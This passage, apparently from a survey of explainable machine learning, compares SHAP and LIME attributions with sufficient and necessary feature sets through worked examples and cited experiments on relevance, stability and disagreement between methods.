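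The retraining experiment may not answer this objection. Backward selection chooses pixels to support the class that the original network predicted, so their positions can reveal that prediction, and a new network might learn to read it from them. The results fit this suspicion rather well, because the new networks' accuracy was close to that of the network that had selected the pixels. New ResNet20 networks trained on pixels selected by a ResNet18 reached 94.9%, compared with 92.5% for ResNet20 on whole images. New ResNet18 networks trained on pixels selected by a ResNet20 reached only 92.5%, compared with their usual 95.2%.

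On ImageNet, the advantage over random pixels is also weaker. New Inception v3 networks trained on a selected 10% of the pixels gave the right label 71.4% of the time, compared with 64.5% for those trained on a random 10%. When five guesses were allowed, the random pixels did slightly better, at 85.4% against 83.7%. So a randomly chosen tenth of the pixels is enough to train a fairly accurate classifier.

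Carter and colleagues found two partial remedies, but neither settles the question. Averaging several networks made the explanations larger and the labels more accurate. "Input dropout", which blanks out a random 20% of the pixels during both training and testing, did the same on damaged images, such as blurred or noisy ones. It raised accuracy on these images by 5 to 6 percentage points but lowered it by 1 to 3 points on clean ones. One would expect these results if the networks had been relying on fragile patterns, but a network trained on incomplete images should also be harder to trigger with a few stray pixels.

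The experiments show that these networks can be almost certain of a label when hardly any of the image is visible, which is a fault if a network is supposed to be unsure when it has little information. They don't show that the same pixels drive the decision when the whole photograph is visible. A more direct test would be to mask only the selected pixels and see whether the label changes, in line with the third condition on a collection of sets. Carter and colleagues computed only one set per image in the CIFAR-10 experiments, so they didn't test that condition.

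### Newer image and language models

Vision transformers have replaced convolutional networks in many uses, and the evidence on them is mixed. Carter and colleagues applied their gradient method to a vision transformer that classified 83.9% of ImageNet test images correctly, and its explanations looked as meaningless as those of the convolutional networks. They show a few examples but don't measure how common this is. In the ReX preprint, by contrast, the vision transformer needed about five times as much of the image as ResNet50 did. Larger explanations tend to be easier for people to recognise, so this could be an improvement, but it could also just mean that this transformer handles masked images differently.

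The text results above come from 2018 networks that are tiny by current standards, so a few per cent of the words may not be enough for a modern language model. The cut-off test is still easy to apply to such a model. If it sorts messages into "spam" and "not spam", its probability for the word "spam" can serve as the score, and a placeholder can replace the words outside the explanation.

The search is harder to apply to long prompts, because finding a single set in a 1,000-word prompt would take about 500,000 runs of the model. Treating whole sentences as features would reduce this to 1,275 runs for a prompt of 50 sentences, but the explanation could then no longer pick out individual words. The gradient version also takes fewer runs, but it needs the model's internals, which companies that sell access to their models often don't provide.

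## When importance scores and sufficient sets disagree

With the all-absent baseline, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/2 in both the OR and AND classifiers, although either feature alone is sufficient for OR, while AND requires both. Importance scores and sufficient sets can be computed from the same value function, so the difference must be lost when that function is reduced to one score per feature.

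| Features taken from the input | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1 | 0 |
| Second only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

For the OR and AND classifiers, a sufficient set is any row of the table where the output is already 1. A Shapley value averages the differences between rows. With OR, a feature changes the output only if it is added first, and with AND only if it is added second, so the averages are equal. A table for n features has 2ⁿ rows but yields only n Shapley values, so very different tables can produce the same values.

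Using the average output as the reference gives OR and AND different scores, but the difference doesn't help anyone looking for a sufficient set. Each feature gets 1/8 with OR, as in Štrumbelj and Kononenko's example, and 3/8 with AND, so the scores are smaller for OR even though one feature is enough to determine its output.

The sufficient sets don't determine the importance scores either. If the lender gave 3.5 points for a steady income instead of 3, income's Shapley value for the loan score would rise to 3.5 under the all-absent baseline, but the applicant's four minimal sufficient sets would stay the same.

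### A feature that fixes the output and scores zero

In an example from Létoffé and colleagues, the two explanations seem to contradict each other outright. A regression tree, which is a decision tree that outputs numbers, has two yes-or-no features:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |

At the input (1, 1), the output is 1. Feature 1 guarantees this output whatever the value of feature 2, and it is the only minimal sufficient set. But the SHAP score is 0 for feature 1 and 0.25 for feature 2.

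The calculation uses four average outputs, with all four inputs equally likely. The average is 3/4 when neither feature is known, 1 when only feature 1 is known, 5/4 when only feature 2 is known, and 1 when both are known.

- If feature 1 comes first, it raises the average from 3/4 to 1. If it comes second, it lowers it from 5/4 to 1. Its score is (1/4 − 1/4) / 2 = 0.
- If feature 2 comes first, it raises the average from 3/4 to 5/4. If it comes second, it leaves the average at 1. Its score is (1/2 + 0) / 2 = 1/4.

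Feature 1's score of 0 comes from two real effects that cancel out. The score depends on the baseline. With (0, 0) as a fixed baseline, feature 1 gets 1/2 and feature 2 gets 1, so feature 1 still ranks second even though it fixes the output. With (0, 1) as the baseline, feature 1 gets −1/2 and feature 2 gets 0.

### Arbitrary class numbers

Létoffé and colleagues give another example, a classifier with three features and four classes, numbered 0, 1, 4 and 7. One feature guarantees class 1 but gets a SHAP score of 0, while the two irrelevant features get about 0.08 and −0.5. One objection is that class numbers are only names, so averaging them is meaningless. If we instead explain whether the class is 1, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, the feature that guarantees the class gets 1/2 and the other two get 0, in agreement with the sufficient set. The same change removes the disagreement for the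 regression tree. The objection has some force because people normally apply SHAP to the score or probability of a class.

Létoffé and colleagues answer it with models whose outputs are real numbers. In one, both features range from −1/2 to 3/2. If feature 1 is at least 1/2, the output equals feature 1. Otherwise, the output is feature 2 minus 2 if feature 2 is below 1/2, and feature 2 plus 1 if it isn't. At (1, 1) the output is 1, and feature 1 alone determines it. Because such a model can produce outputs that differ by tiny amounts, they treat two outputs as the same if they differ by no more than a small tolerance, set below 1/4. Feature 1 is still the only relevant feature, and its SHAP score is still 0, while feature 2 gets 1/2.

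That function jumps when feature 1 crosses 1/2, so they also construct one in which a small change to the input can only make a proportionately small change to the output. This second function outputs 1 whenever feature 1 is 1. Feature 1 again gets a score of 0, and feature 2's score equals a constant in the formula that can be any positive number.

The disagreement also occurs in classifiers with yes-or-no outputs. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, with any number of yes-or-no features, irrelevant features can have higher Shapley values than relevant ones. In a decision tree from *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), the only irrelevant feature has the largest absolute Shapley value of the four features.

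A small case is easy to build. Suppose a second lender approves anyone who has a guarantor, or has no other loan, or has both savings and long employment. An applicant with a guarantor, another loan, savings and long employment gets approved. There are two minimal sufficient sets, the guarantor alone and savings together with employment. The other loan is in neither, so it is irrelevant. If each of the four features is present half the time, independently of the rest, the SHAP scores for the approval are:

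| Feature of the applicant | SHAP score | Relevant? |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantor | 0.141 | Yes |
| Another loan | −0.068 | No |
| Savings | 0.057 | Yes |
| Long employment | 0.057 | Yes |

In absolute size, the irrelevant loan outscores both savings and employment.

### The case against SHAP scores

João Marques-Silva and several co-authors have argued from such examples since *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that SHAP is unsound as a measure of importance. The argument runs roughly as follows:

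1. If a feature belongs to no minimal sufficient set, it is unimportant for the decision. Once the features in any of those sets are fixed, it can take any value and the decision stays the same.
2. A measure of importance should therefore give 0 to irrelevant features, and only to them.
3. SHAP gives non-zero scores to some irrelevant features and 0 to some relevant ones.
4. SHAP scores can therefore mislead people about which features mattered.

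Anyone can check by arithmetic that SHAP scores and feature relevance can disagree. The dispute is over whether a score should be 0 exactly when a feature is irrelevant. Létoffé and colleagues (2026) call scores "misleading" whenever they break this rule. Under that definition, arithmetic is enough to establish that SHAP scores can be misleading, without any evidence about what people believe after seeing them.

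One can reply that SHAP has a different purpose, which is to divide the difference between an output and the average output. In the regression tree this difference is 1 − 3/4 = 1/4, and the scores of 0 and 1/4 add up to it. Feature 2 affects the output when feature 1 is unknown, so the dummy axiom doesn't require its score to be 0. No axiom rules out a score of 0 for a feature that matters.

In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) consider the objection that the two approaches measure different things. They answer that advocates of Shapley values promised more than a way to divide credit for the output among the features. Štrumbelj and Kononenko wrote in 2010 that the contributions would reflect "any effect the features might have" on the output. Feature 1's score of 0 contradicts that claim on any ordinary reading of "effect", although the theorem behind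 it still holds. Huang and Marques-Silva also can't see how any interpretation of the scores could keep them from misleading people when a decisive feature gets 0 and an irrelevant one gets the largest score.

The other reply is that relevance is a chosen standard, and not always the one people want. The second lender's applicant has another loan. Without it, approval would have been certain whatever else was true, so the loan counted against the applicant, and its SHAP score is negative for this reason. By the standard of relevance, though, the loan is as unimportant as a feature the lender never looks at. The same is true of any fact that can only count against the decision, because fixing it never helps to guarantee the decision. A rule that gives 0 to every irrelevant feature would therefore hide all such facts.

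Relevance also depends on which outputs count as the same. In the regression tree, suppose an output difference of 1/2 is too small to matter. With feature 2 fixed at 1, the output is either 1 or 3/2, so feature 2 is now a sufficient set by itself and both features are relevant.

Huang and Marques-Silva support their standard with a result about adversarial examples, which are inputs changed so that the model gives a different answer. They prove that an adversarial example that changes no more features than necessary changes only relevant ones. But the changed features form a contrastive set, and the duality between contrastive and sufficient sets already implies that every feature in a contrastive set is relevant. The result restates the standard in other terms, so it gives little independent reason to adopt it.

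The replies justify the non-zero scores of irrelevant features fairly well, but they are less convincing about feature 1's score of 0. Most people who see a 0 will conclude that the feature doesn't matter, yet in the regression tree feature 1 is the only feature that can change the output by itself. This is another reason not to infer sufficiency or necessity from a SHAP score. Létoffé and colleagues go further and say that researchers ought to reassess the most significant conclusions drawn with the SHAP tool. That seems too broad, because whether a study needs reassessment depends on whether it used the scores to infer sufficiency or necessity.

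### How often the order is wrong

Huang and Marques-Silva tested whether the problem occurs outside constructed examples by computing exact Shapley values and all minimal sufficient sets for two decision trees published by other researchers. They counted the inputs for which at least one irrelevant feature had a larger absolute score than at least one relevant feature. They found 151 such inputs out of 768 for a medical tree with nine features, and 82 out of 486 for a tree that classifies fruit as ripe or unripe. For five classifiers they built from public datasets, the share was between 11.5% and 33.3% of the inputs tested.

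These shares are a poor measure of how serious the errors are. An input counts if even one pair of features is in the wrong order, including when both scores are close to 0. Some of the pairs also involve evidence against the decision. For one patient, the medical tree has two minimal sufficient sets, age over five with living in a rural area, and age over five with no vomiting. Location and vomiting each score 0.045, while the absence of petechiae (small spots of bleeding under the skin) is irrelevant but scores −0.143. For some other patients, the presence of petechiae is enough by itself for the same label, so a negative score for their absence makes sense.

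A score of exactly 0 for a relevant feature was much rarer. Huang and Marques-Silva report it for two of the medical tree's inputs. In both, the feature belonged only to the largest of four minimal sufficient sets, and another feature was sufficient by itself. This is a milder failure than in the regression tree, where the only relevant feature scored 0.

### Testing the top-ranked features

Exact calculations are rarely possible for larger models, but researchers can still test whether the features that LIME and SHAP rank highest are necessary or sufficient. Mothilal, Tan and colleagues (2020) did this in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* for models trained on three datasets about personal income, online loans and German credit applicants. They used two programs to search for counterfactuals for 200 test inputs from each dataset.

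To test whether a feature was necessary, they let the programs change only that feature, asked for between one and eight different counterfactuals, and measured the share the programs found. To test whether it was sufficient, they fixed the feature and let the programs change everything else. If the feature were sufficient, the programs would find no counterfactuals.

On the German credit data, which has 20 features, none of the three top-ranked features reached 50% on the necessity test, and many scored below 30%. The programs found almost all the counterfactuals even when they could change only the features outside the top three. On the income and German credit data, fixing a top-ranked feature made almost no difference to the search for counterfactuals, so the sufficiency scores were near 0.

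The online loan data had one dominant feature, the grade that the lending company assigns to each loan. LIME ranked it first for 98% of the inputs and SHAP for 73%. Changing LIME's top feature was nearly always enough to produce one counterfactual. But when one of the programs generated a varied set of counterfactuals, the top feature's sufficiency score stayed below 20%.

These results are weaker evidence against the importance rankings than they seem. Whatever the explanation method, a single feature is often neither necessary nor sufficient. For the first loan applicant, every minimal sufficient set is a pair, and losing any one feature would not change the decision. The comparison with the rest is also uneven, since it sets one feature against 17. When the programs have to find eight different counterfactuals by changing one yes-or-no feature, they can find at most one, because the feature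 has only one other value. Mothilal and colleagues did find that higher-ranked features generally had higher necessity scores, with one exception, so the rankings carried some information about necessity.

They also ranked the features by how often the counterfactuals changed them. On the German credit data, the two features that came top in 98% of cases for one program were only 13th and 18th in LIME's ranking. This disagreement could matter a lot to someone who wants a different decision, because the easiest changes may be to features that LIME ranks low.

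Mothilal and colleagues based their tests on an adaptation of Halpern's definition. Chockler and Halpern use the example of the three votes to criticise this adaptation, but they accept the experimental results.

### Rankings of all the features

In *On the Impact of Neighbourhood Sampling to Satisfy Sufficiency and Necessity Criteria*, Pawar, Beder and colleagues (2024) compared the rankings of all features instead of only the top three. They trained a linear classifier on each of three medical datasets. A feature's sufficiency score was the share of nearby cases with the opposite label that switched to the patient's label when given the patient's value for that feature. Its necessity score was the share of nearby cases with the patient's label and feature value that changed label when that value changed.

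They then compared each ranking with the LIME and SHAP rankings using Kendall's τ, a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The table shows averages over several ways of choosing the samples.

| Dataset | Features | SHAP and sufficiency | SHAP and necessity | LIME and sufficiency | LIME and necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 7 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
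| Heart disease | 13 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Cervical cancer | 24 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

SHAP did better than LIME throughout, but its correlations were moderate at best, although the models were linear and should have been easy to explain. The choice of reference samples made a large difference. For heart disease, SHAP's correlation with sufficiency was 0.62 when it used only cases with the opposite label and 0.21 when it used only cases with the same label. This makes sense because comparing a patient with people who got the other label shows what separates the two groups. Choosing suitable reference samples can therefore make attributions reflect sufficiency or necessity more closely, without changing the method.

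The gap between sufficiency and necessity is wider on images. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* tested several popular attribution methods on 20 brain scans that a network had labelled as haemorrhages and on 100 photographs of smiling people. Keeping only the pixels with the highest attributions often preserved the network's output. Removing them did not reduce the output to its level when the network has no information about the image, so the remaining pixels still supported the label.

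In the scans, a small sufficient set contained one or two of the haemorrhages, never all of them, because one can be enough for the label. A necessary set had to include at least part of every haemorrhage. A doctor who looked only at the sufficient set could easily miss some of the bleeding that the network had detected.

### Scoring sets for sufficiency and necessity

Several researchers have tried to get the strengths of both kinds of explanation. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, give two numbers to a condition c, such as "has a steady income", for a decision y:

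- Sufficiency: P(decision is y | c holds)
- Necessity: P(c holds | decision is y)

They compare these to precision and recall, two standard measures of a classifier's accuracy. The sufficiency of a condition is how often it leads to the decision, and its necessity is how many of the cases with that decision it covers. For the first lender, with all 16 possible applications equally likely, nine lead to an approval:

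| Condition | Sufficiency | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | 5/8 | 5/9 |
| No defaults | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Steady income | 7/8 | 7/9 |
| Steady income and no defaults | 1 | 4/9 |
| At least one of the four minimal sets | 1 | 1 |

Adding the no-defaults condition to the income condition raises the sufficiency to 1 but lowers the necessity from 7/9 to 4/9, because fewer approvals meet both conditions. Together, the four minimal sets account for every approval. Necessity here is weaker than in the definition of a necessary feature, since income has a necessity of 7/9 even though the applicant would still get the loan without it.

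Watson and colleagues based a search method called LENS on these measures. The user sets a minimum sufficiency and says which conditions are preferable, for example shorter ones. LENS goes through the candidates in order of preference and keeps those that reach the minimum, skipping any candidate if it has already kept a preferable alternative. It then reports how many of the cases with that decision the kept conditions cover together. A low figure indicates that there are other routes to the same decision.

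Watson and colleagues also prove that, for a yes-or-no decision, SHAP's value function v measures sufficiency. For the loan approval, v({income}) is the 7/8 in the table above. A feature's Shapley value is the average amount by which adding it to a set increases the set's sufficiency. *Unifying Formal Explanations* uses the same kind of function to describe sufficient sets, as the smallest sets S for which v(S) reaches a chosen level. An attribution averages over all the sets, including many that fall well short of the level a sufficient set must reach.

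### One set between sufficiency and necessity

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* looks for a single set of limited size that does well on both counts. It measures two gaps for a set S:

- The sufficiency gap is the distance between the model's actual output and its average output when only S is kept.
- The necessity gap is the distance between the average output when S is removed and the average output when everything is removed.

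The method then minimises a weighted sum:

α · (sufficiency gap) + (1 − α) · (necessity gap)

The weighted sum counts only sufficiency when α = 1 and only necessity when α = 0. For any α in between, if the weighted sum is ε, the sufficiency gap is at most ε/α and the necessity gap is at most ε/(1 − α). For example, if the weighted sum is 0.05 and α = 1/2, neither gap is more than 0.1.

These gaps distinguish OR from AND. With the all-absent baseline, a single feature has a sufficiency gap of 0 and a necessity gap of 1 for OR, while for AND the gaps are 1 and 0. At α = 1/2 the weighted sum is 1/2 for both classifiers, so the distinction disappears, as it does in the Shapley values. The weighted sum is related to the Shapley value because, if we treat S as one player and all the other features as a second player, minimising the sum at α = 1/2 maximises a lower bound on the Shapley value of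 S.

In experiments with a model that predicts income from ten features, the best set changed considerably as α moved from 0 to 1. For the smiling faces, the sufficient set contained only the mouth. The necessary set also included mainly the dimples and the eyes, and it was sufficient too. When the researchers generated new content for the necessary set and kept the rest of the photograph, half of the new faces had no smile. A set that satisfies both conditions explains the decision more fully, but it is usually larger and requires choosing a value for α.

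### Attributions built from sufficient sets

Scores can also be computed from the sufficient sets. A "formal feature attribution" scores each feature by the fraction of minimal sufficient sets that contain it. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) presents it as a way to report the influence of every set when there are too many to show. For the first loan applicant, income is in three of the four sets and gets 3/4. The features "no defaults" and "long employment" get 1/2 each, and savings gets 1/4.

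Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley formula but replace the value function with one where v(S) is 1 if S is a sufficient set and 0 if it isn't. The scores are then 0 for irrelevant features and positive for relevant ones, and renumbering the classes doesn't change them. In the regression tree, feature 1 gets 1 and feature 2 gets 0. For the first loan applicant, the scores equal the Shapley values for the approval with the all-absent baseline, because an absent feature is also the worst case.

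The second lender's applicant shows how the methods differ:

| Feature | SHAP score | Formal feature attribution | Shapley value of the sufficiency test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantor | 0.141 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Another loan | −0.068 | 0 | 0 |
| Savings | 0.057 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Long employment | 0.057 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

Formal feature attribution scores the guarantor no higher than savings, although the guarantor is sufficient alone and savings are sufficient only with employment. The Shapley version reflects this difference, but it gives each feature 1/2 for both OR and AND. Formal feature attribution distinguishes those two cases, giving each feature 1/2 for OR and 1 for AND. However, it gives every feature 1/2 whether the minimal sets are {1, 2} and {3, 4} or {1, 3} and {2, 4}. So neither kind of score can replace the list of sets, and both omit the evidence that counted against the decision.

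A program called nuSHAP estimates the Shapley values of the sufficiency test by sampling random orders of the features. For complex models it can't check sufficiency over every possible input, so it checks a sample and treats a set of features as sufficient if the sample contains no counterexample.

Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on ten tabular datasets and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, giving both programs the same samples. They measured the overlap between the five highest-ranked features on a scale from 0 to 1, with the most weight on the top few. The average overlap was 0.84 on a dataset of iris flowers and about 0.7 on another small dataset, but it was below 0.5 on most of the larger tabular datasets and below 0.1 on one of them. On MNIST the average was 0.0, and no digit had an overlap above 0.06.

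Létoffé and colleagues conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the two programs. That is too strong for the iris data, although high overlap is easier there because each flower has only four features. The MNIST result probably exaggerates the disagreement. Each digit has 784 pixels, and neighbouring pixels often carry almost the same information, so the top five pixels in two rankings could lie on the same pen stroke without any in common. The comparison does show that the choice of value function can change the ranking completely, even with the same formula and the same samples. Which ranking is better depends on whether one wants to know what guaranteed the decision or what moved the output away from the average.

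## Stability: whether the explanation stays the same when it should

A change in an explanation is a fault only if nothing that should affect it has changed. SHAP and nuSHAP picked almost entirely different top pixels on the handwritten digits, but they use different value functions, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that either method is unstable.

| What changes | Should the explanation change? |
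|---|---|
| Nothing, and the same method runs again | No |
| The input, slightly | Only if the model behaves differently around the new input |
| A setting, such as the neighbourhood width or the background data | Often, because the setting is part of what the numbers mean |
| The model, after retraining | Yes, if the new model uses the features differently |

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, require a method to give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different ones. Without the second requirement, a method that returned the same numbers for every input would count as perfectly stable.

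### Running the method again

TreeSHAP gives the same result every time, and so does the deletion loop for strict sufficient sets if it goes through the features in the same order. LIME and Kernel SHAP usually rely on random samples, so their results vary from run to run, although Kernel SHAP's often vary less. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026), SHAP's values were nearly identical from run to run on two of the datasets.

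Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, describe three sources of uncertainty in LIME: the random sampling, the choice of settings, and variation in how believable its explanations are across inputs. Only the sampling makes repeated runs differ, and sometimes its effect is small. They trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, a program that rates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend, and ran LIME 50 times on each of two defendants. The runs consistently picked the same five features, which included race and age. But on artificial data with eight features, different runs on the same input could pick different features.

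More samples reduce this noise. *What does LIME really see in images?* proves that image LIME's coefficients settle on a fixed limit as the number of copies grows. For a model whose output lies between 0 and 1, they are within ε of the limit, except with probability η, once the number of copies n is at least of the order of

ε⁻² · d⁷ · e^(4/ν²) · log(8d/η)

where d is the number of superpixels and ν is the width of the neighbourhood. Because of the ε⁻², halving the error takes four times as many copies. With 100 superpixels and the default width of 0.25, the two middle factors alone multiply to about 6 × 10⁴¹, while LIME makes 1,000 copies by default. So the proof establishes that the coefficients settle but is no help in choosing how many copies to make.

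A more practical approach is to repeat the run and report how much the results vary. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) measures this as the average rank correlation between all pairs of runs. A few runs usually give a good estimate, although five were too few on one dataset in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*. Each model needs its own estimate. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) measured LIME's run-to-run stability on several datasets for two types of classifier, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was only about 0.43. For the paper's own method, AC4PM, it was about 0.88.

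### Nudging the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested attributions under small changes to the input in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*. If e(x) is the list of attributions for input x, they look for the nearby input x′ that maximises

‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

A large ratio means that a small change in the input can cause a large change in the explanation. The ratio has no ideal value, so it is used only to compare methods.

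LIME and SHAP were both stable for a linear classifier but varied considerably between neighbouring inputs for a small neural network. On handwritten digits, small changes significantly affected every method tested, and LIME most of all. The gradient-based methods were generally more stable than LIME and SHAP, but small changes still affected them. For one photograph of a bull mastiff, a barely visible change moved the network's probability for the breed only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, yet the map of important pixels looked very different.

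The test measures the neighbour whose explanation changes most relative to its distance from x, so a typical small change to the input may affect the explanation much less. For LIME, the score can also mix sampling noise with sensitivity to the input. If each explanation uses new random copies of the input, e(x) and e(x′) differ even when x and x′ are almost identical, and dividing that difference by a tiny distance greatly inflates the score.

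A model may combine the features differently at a new input and still give the same probability, so an unchanged probability doesn't prove that the explanation should stay the same. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think the right standard depends on the purpose. Someone debugging a model needs to see every influence on the output, including erratic ones, but someone using the model to learn about a disease needs the influences that persist across similar patients, and may want an explanation more stable than the model itself.

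Averaging over a wider neighbourhood gives that kind of stability. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that, for a continuous variant of LIME and for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, the ratio above can never exceed

(steepest slope of the model) / (2σ)

where σ is the spread of the copies. Doubling the spread halves the limit, but the explanation then describes a larger region around the input and may miss what is special about the input itself.

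Strict sufficient sets have a different kind of stability. If a steady income and no defaults guarantee approval for one applicant, they guarantee it for everyone who has both, and the set is minimal for all of them. If the applicant spends all their savings, three of the four minimal sufficient sets stay the same because they don't include savings. The Shapley values for the approval all change, from 5/12, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/12 to 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0 with the all-absent baseline. Both results are correct. Any two of the remaining three features are now enough, so income no longer has an advantage over the other two.

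This stability covers only changes to the features outside the set. If a set fixes income at exactly 60,000, it gives no guarantee for an income of 59,999.

### Image crops that stop working after a tiny shift

An image region that is enough for a classifier to assign a label can stop being enough when its borders change slightly. In *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019) cut every square of a given size out of 500 ImageNet photographs and resized the squares to fit the network. They counted a square as correctly classified if the right label was among the network's top five guesses. Then they moved the square by one pixel, or shortened its sides by two pixels, and checked again.

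Of the three networks tested, ResNet was the most sensitive to slight shrinking of the square, a change people can hardly see. When the square's side was 20% of the image's shorter side, at least one slight shrinking changed the result from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, for nearly 8% of the squares. For about 1 square in 250, every way of shrinking it by two pixels changed the result. Even when the square covered most of the image, with a side of 80%, nearly 2% of the squares were sensitive.

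Squares that needed no resizing gave the same results, so resizing alone does not explain them. Training a smaller network on cropped images, or with standard techniques against overfitting, made sensitive squares less common but did not eliminate them.

An explanation that names one of these squares as sufficient is therefore true, but it becomes false if the square moves by a pixel. The instability comes from the network, so a method that gave the same answer for the original and shifted squares would be wrong about one of them. Telling users how far the borders can move before the label changes would still help. A crop differs slightly from a threshold explanation, because the network receives the square enlarged and without a masked background, but masked images may well have the same problem.

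### Changing a setting

The neighbourhood width can greatly affect which features LIME picks. Zhang and colleagues divided artificial data into six regions, and in each region three of the eight features determined the label. In some regions, LIME mostly picked features that separate the regions instead of those that determine the label within the region. For one such input, LIME picked the right three when the neighbourhood was a tenth as wide. If the aim was to explain that region, more copies at the original width would only have made LIME pick the wrong features more consistently.

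How an image is divided into superpixels matters too. *What does LIME really see in images?* shows that, with a very wide neighbourhood, the limit of a superpixel's coefficient is

2 · (average output with the superpixel visible − average output overall)

Suppose a model outputs 1 when the whole of a certain shape is visible and 0 when any part of it is greyed out. If the shape lies inside one superpixel, half the copies show it, so that superpixel's coefficient is 2 × (1 − 1/2) = 1. If the shape spans two superpixels, each gets 2 × (1/2 − 1/4) = 1/2, and if it spans three, each gets 1/4. The model and the photograph are the same in all three cases. The coefficients are all correct, but readers need the map of superpixels to interpret them.

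When a method learns an explanation from data, the explanation can also depend on which data it gets. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) introduces SNRE, which explains a region of inputs at once, and tests it by adding noise to the data it learns from. On a mushroom dataset, the regions learned at every noise level overlapped almost perfectly with those learned without added noise. This is encouraging, although classifying mushrooms is easy for most methods.

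### An experiment with binned ages

Data preparation is another setting, and often nobody records it. For example, many companies group ages into bands before giving them to a model. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured how this affects SHAP and LIME explanations and compared the effect with each method's noise.

The model was a random forest of 200 trees, trained on 1994 US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. After training, Patel kept the forest fixed and replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band. The six conditions used 3, 5 or 10 bands, either of equal width or with roughly equal numbers of people. With three bands of equal width, for example, every age under about 41 became 29.2.

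Patel explained the predictions for the same 120 people in every condition, running Kernel SHAP three times and LIME five times for each person, with LIME's own binning switched off so that it would not interfere. Patel measured the noise by comparing repeated runs on the original ages. The table gives the median change in the attribution for age, divided by that noise.

| Age bands | SHAP: change ÷ noise | LIME: change ÷ noise | People whose label changed |
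|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 | 5.8% |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 | 1.7% |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.1 | 0.8% |
| 3, equal numbers | 17.0 | 1.2 | 1.7% |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 1.0 | 3.3% |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.8% |

Binning changed SHAP's values for age by more than the method's noise in all six conditions, but it changed LIME's by more than its noise only with three bands. LIME's results for the same person also varied more between runs, with a spread 2.5 to 4.6 times as large as SHAP's after both methods' values were scaled to shares of the total attribution. A ratio below 1 can still reflect an effect of binning on LIME, because Patel used the same random samples before and after binning, which made effects smaller than the noise visible in the table. Comparing two ordinary LIME runs would not have revealed these effects.

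Binning age hardly changed the feature rankings. The median rank correlation between the original and binned explanations was at least 0.979 for both methods, and the median overlap of the top three features was complete in every condition. Rerunning LIME on the original ages changed the ranking more, with a correlation of 0.944. Someone who reads only the top three features would usually notice no change, but they might get a rather different answer about how much their age counted. With three bands of equal width, age's share of the total SHAP attribution changed by about 5 percentage points, and age moved at least one place in the SHAP ranking for 80% of the people.

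The usual checks would not have detected this. The forest's accuracy stayed almost the same, yet depending on the condition, 45% to 94% of the people kept the same label but had an unusually large change in their SHAP value for age. LIME reports how well its small model fits, but the median fit also stayed at about 0.54, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

SHAP's larger response isn't necessarily a weakness. Patel proves that, for Kernel SHAP, binning the ages in front of a fixed model is equivalent to explaining the original model with the person's age and the background people's ages changed. The model received different inputs, so different values may have been correct. SHAP's changes also correlated with changes in the predicted probability (0.42 to 0.76), while LIME's barely did. Shapley values must add up to the difference between the model's output and the reference output, so some of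 them must change when the output does. In LIME, the constant term can absorb the change. LIME's linear fit may also average out the steps between age bands, in which case it would look stable because it missed them.

Patel can't separate these causes, and draws no conclusion about which method is better. The experiment covers one feature, one dataset and one type of model, so the ratios will differ elsewhere. The advice to measure the noise first applies more widely. Without that measurement, four of LIME's six results would have looked like binning effects that a user could detect.

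### When different methods disagree

Patel compared each method with itself, but many practitioners run several methods on the same prediction and hope that they agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used more than one method and 21 had often run into disagreements. Nearly all of them said that the raw numbers from different methods aren't comparable. They were concerned about differences in the top features, their order and their signs. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

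Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods, using enough samples that noise should not have been the main cause of any differences.

- On COMPAS data with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants, so their rankings ran in roughly opposite directions.
- On news articles, most pairs agreed on both the word and its rank for fewer than 10% of the top 11 words.
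- On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both used the same superpixels. Two gradient-based methods that rank single pixels, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, had a correlation of 0.001.

Some of the agreement scores would be high even by chance. For COMPAS, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven features. Any two sets of five share at least three features, so the overlap can't be lower than 60%, and random rankings would average 71%. The rank correlations don't have this problem.

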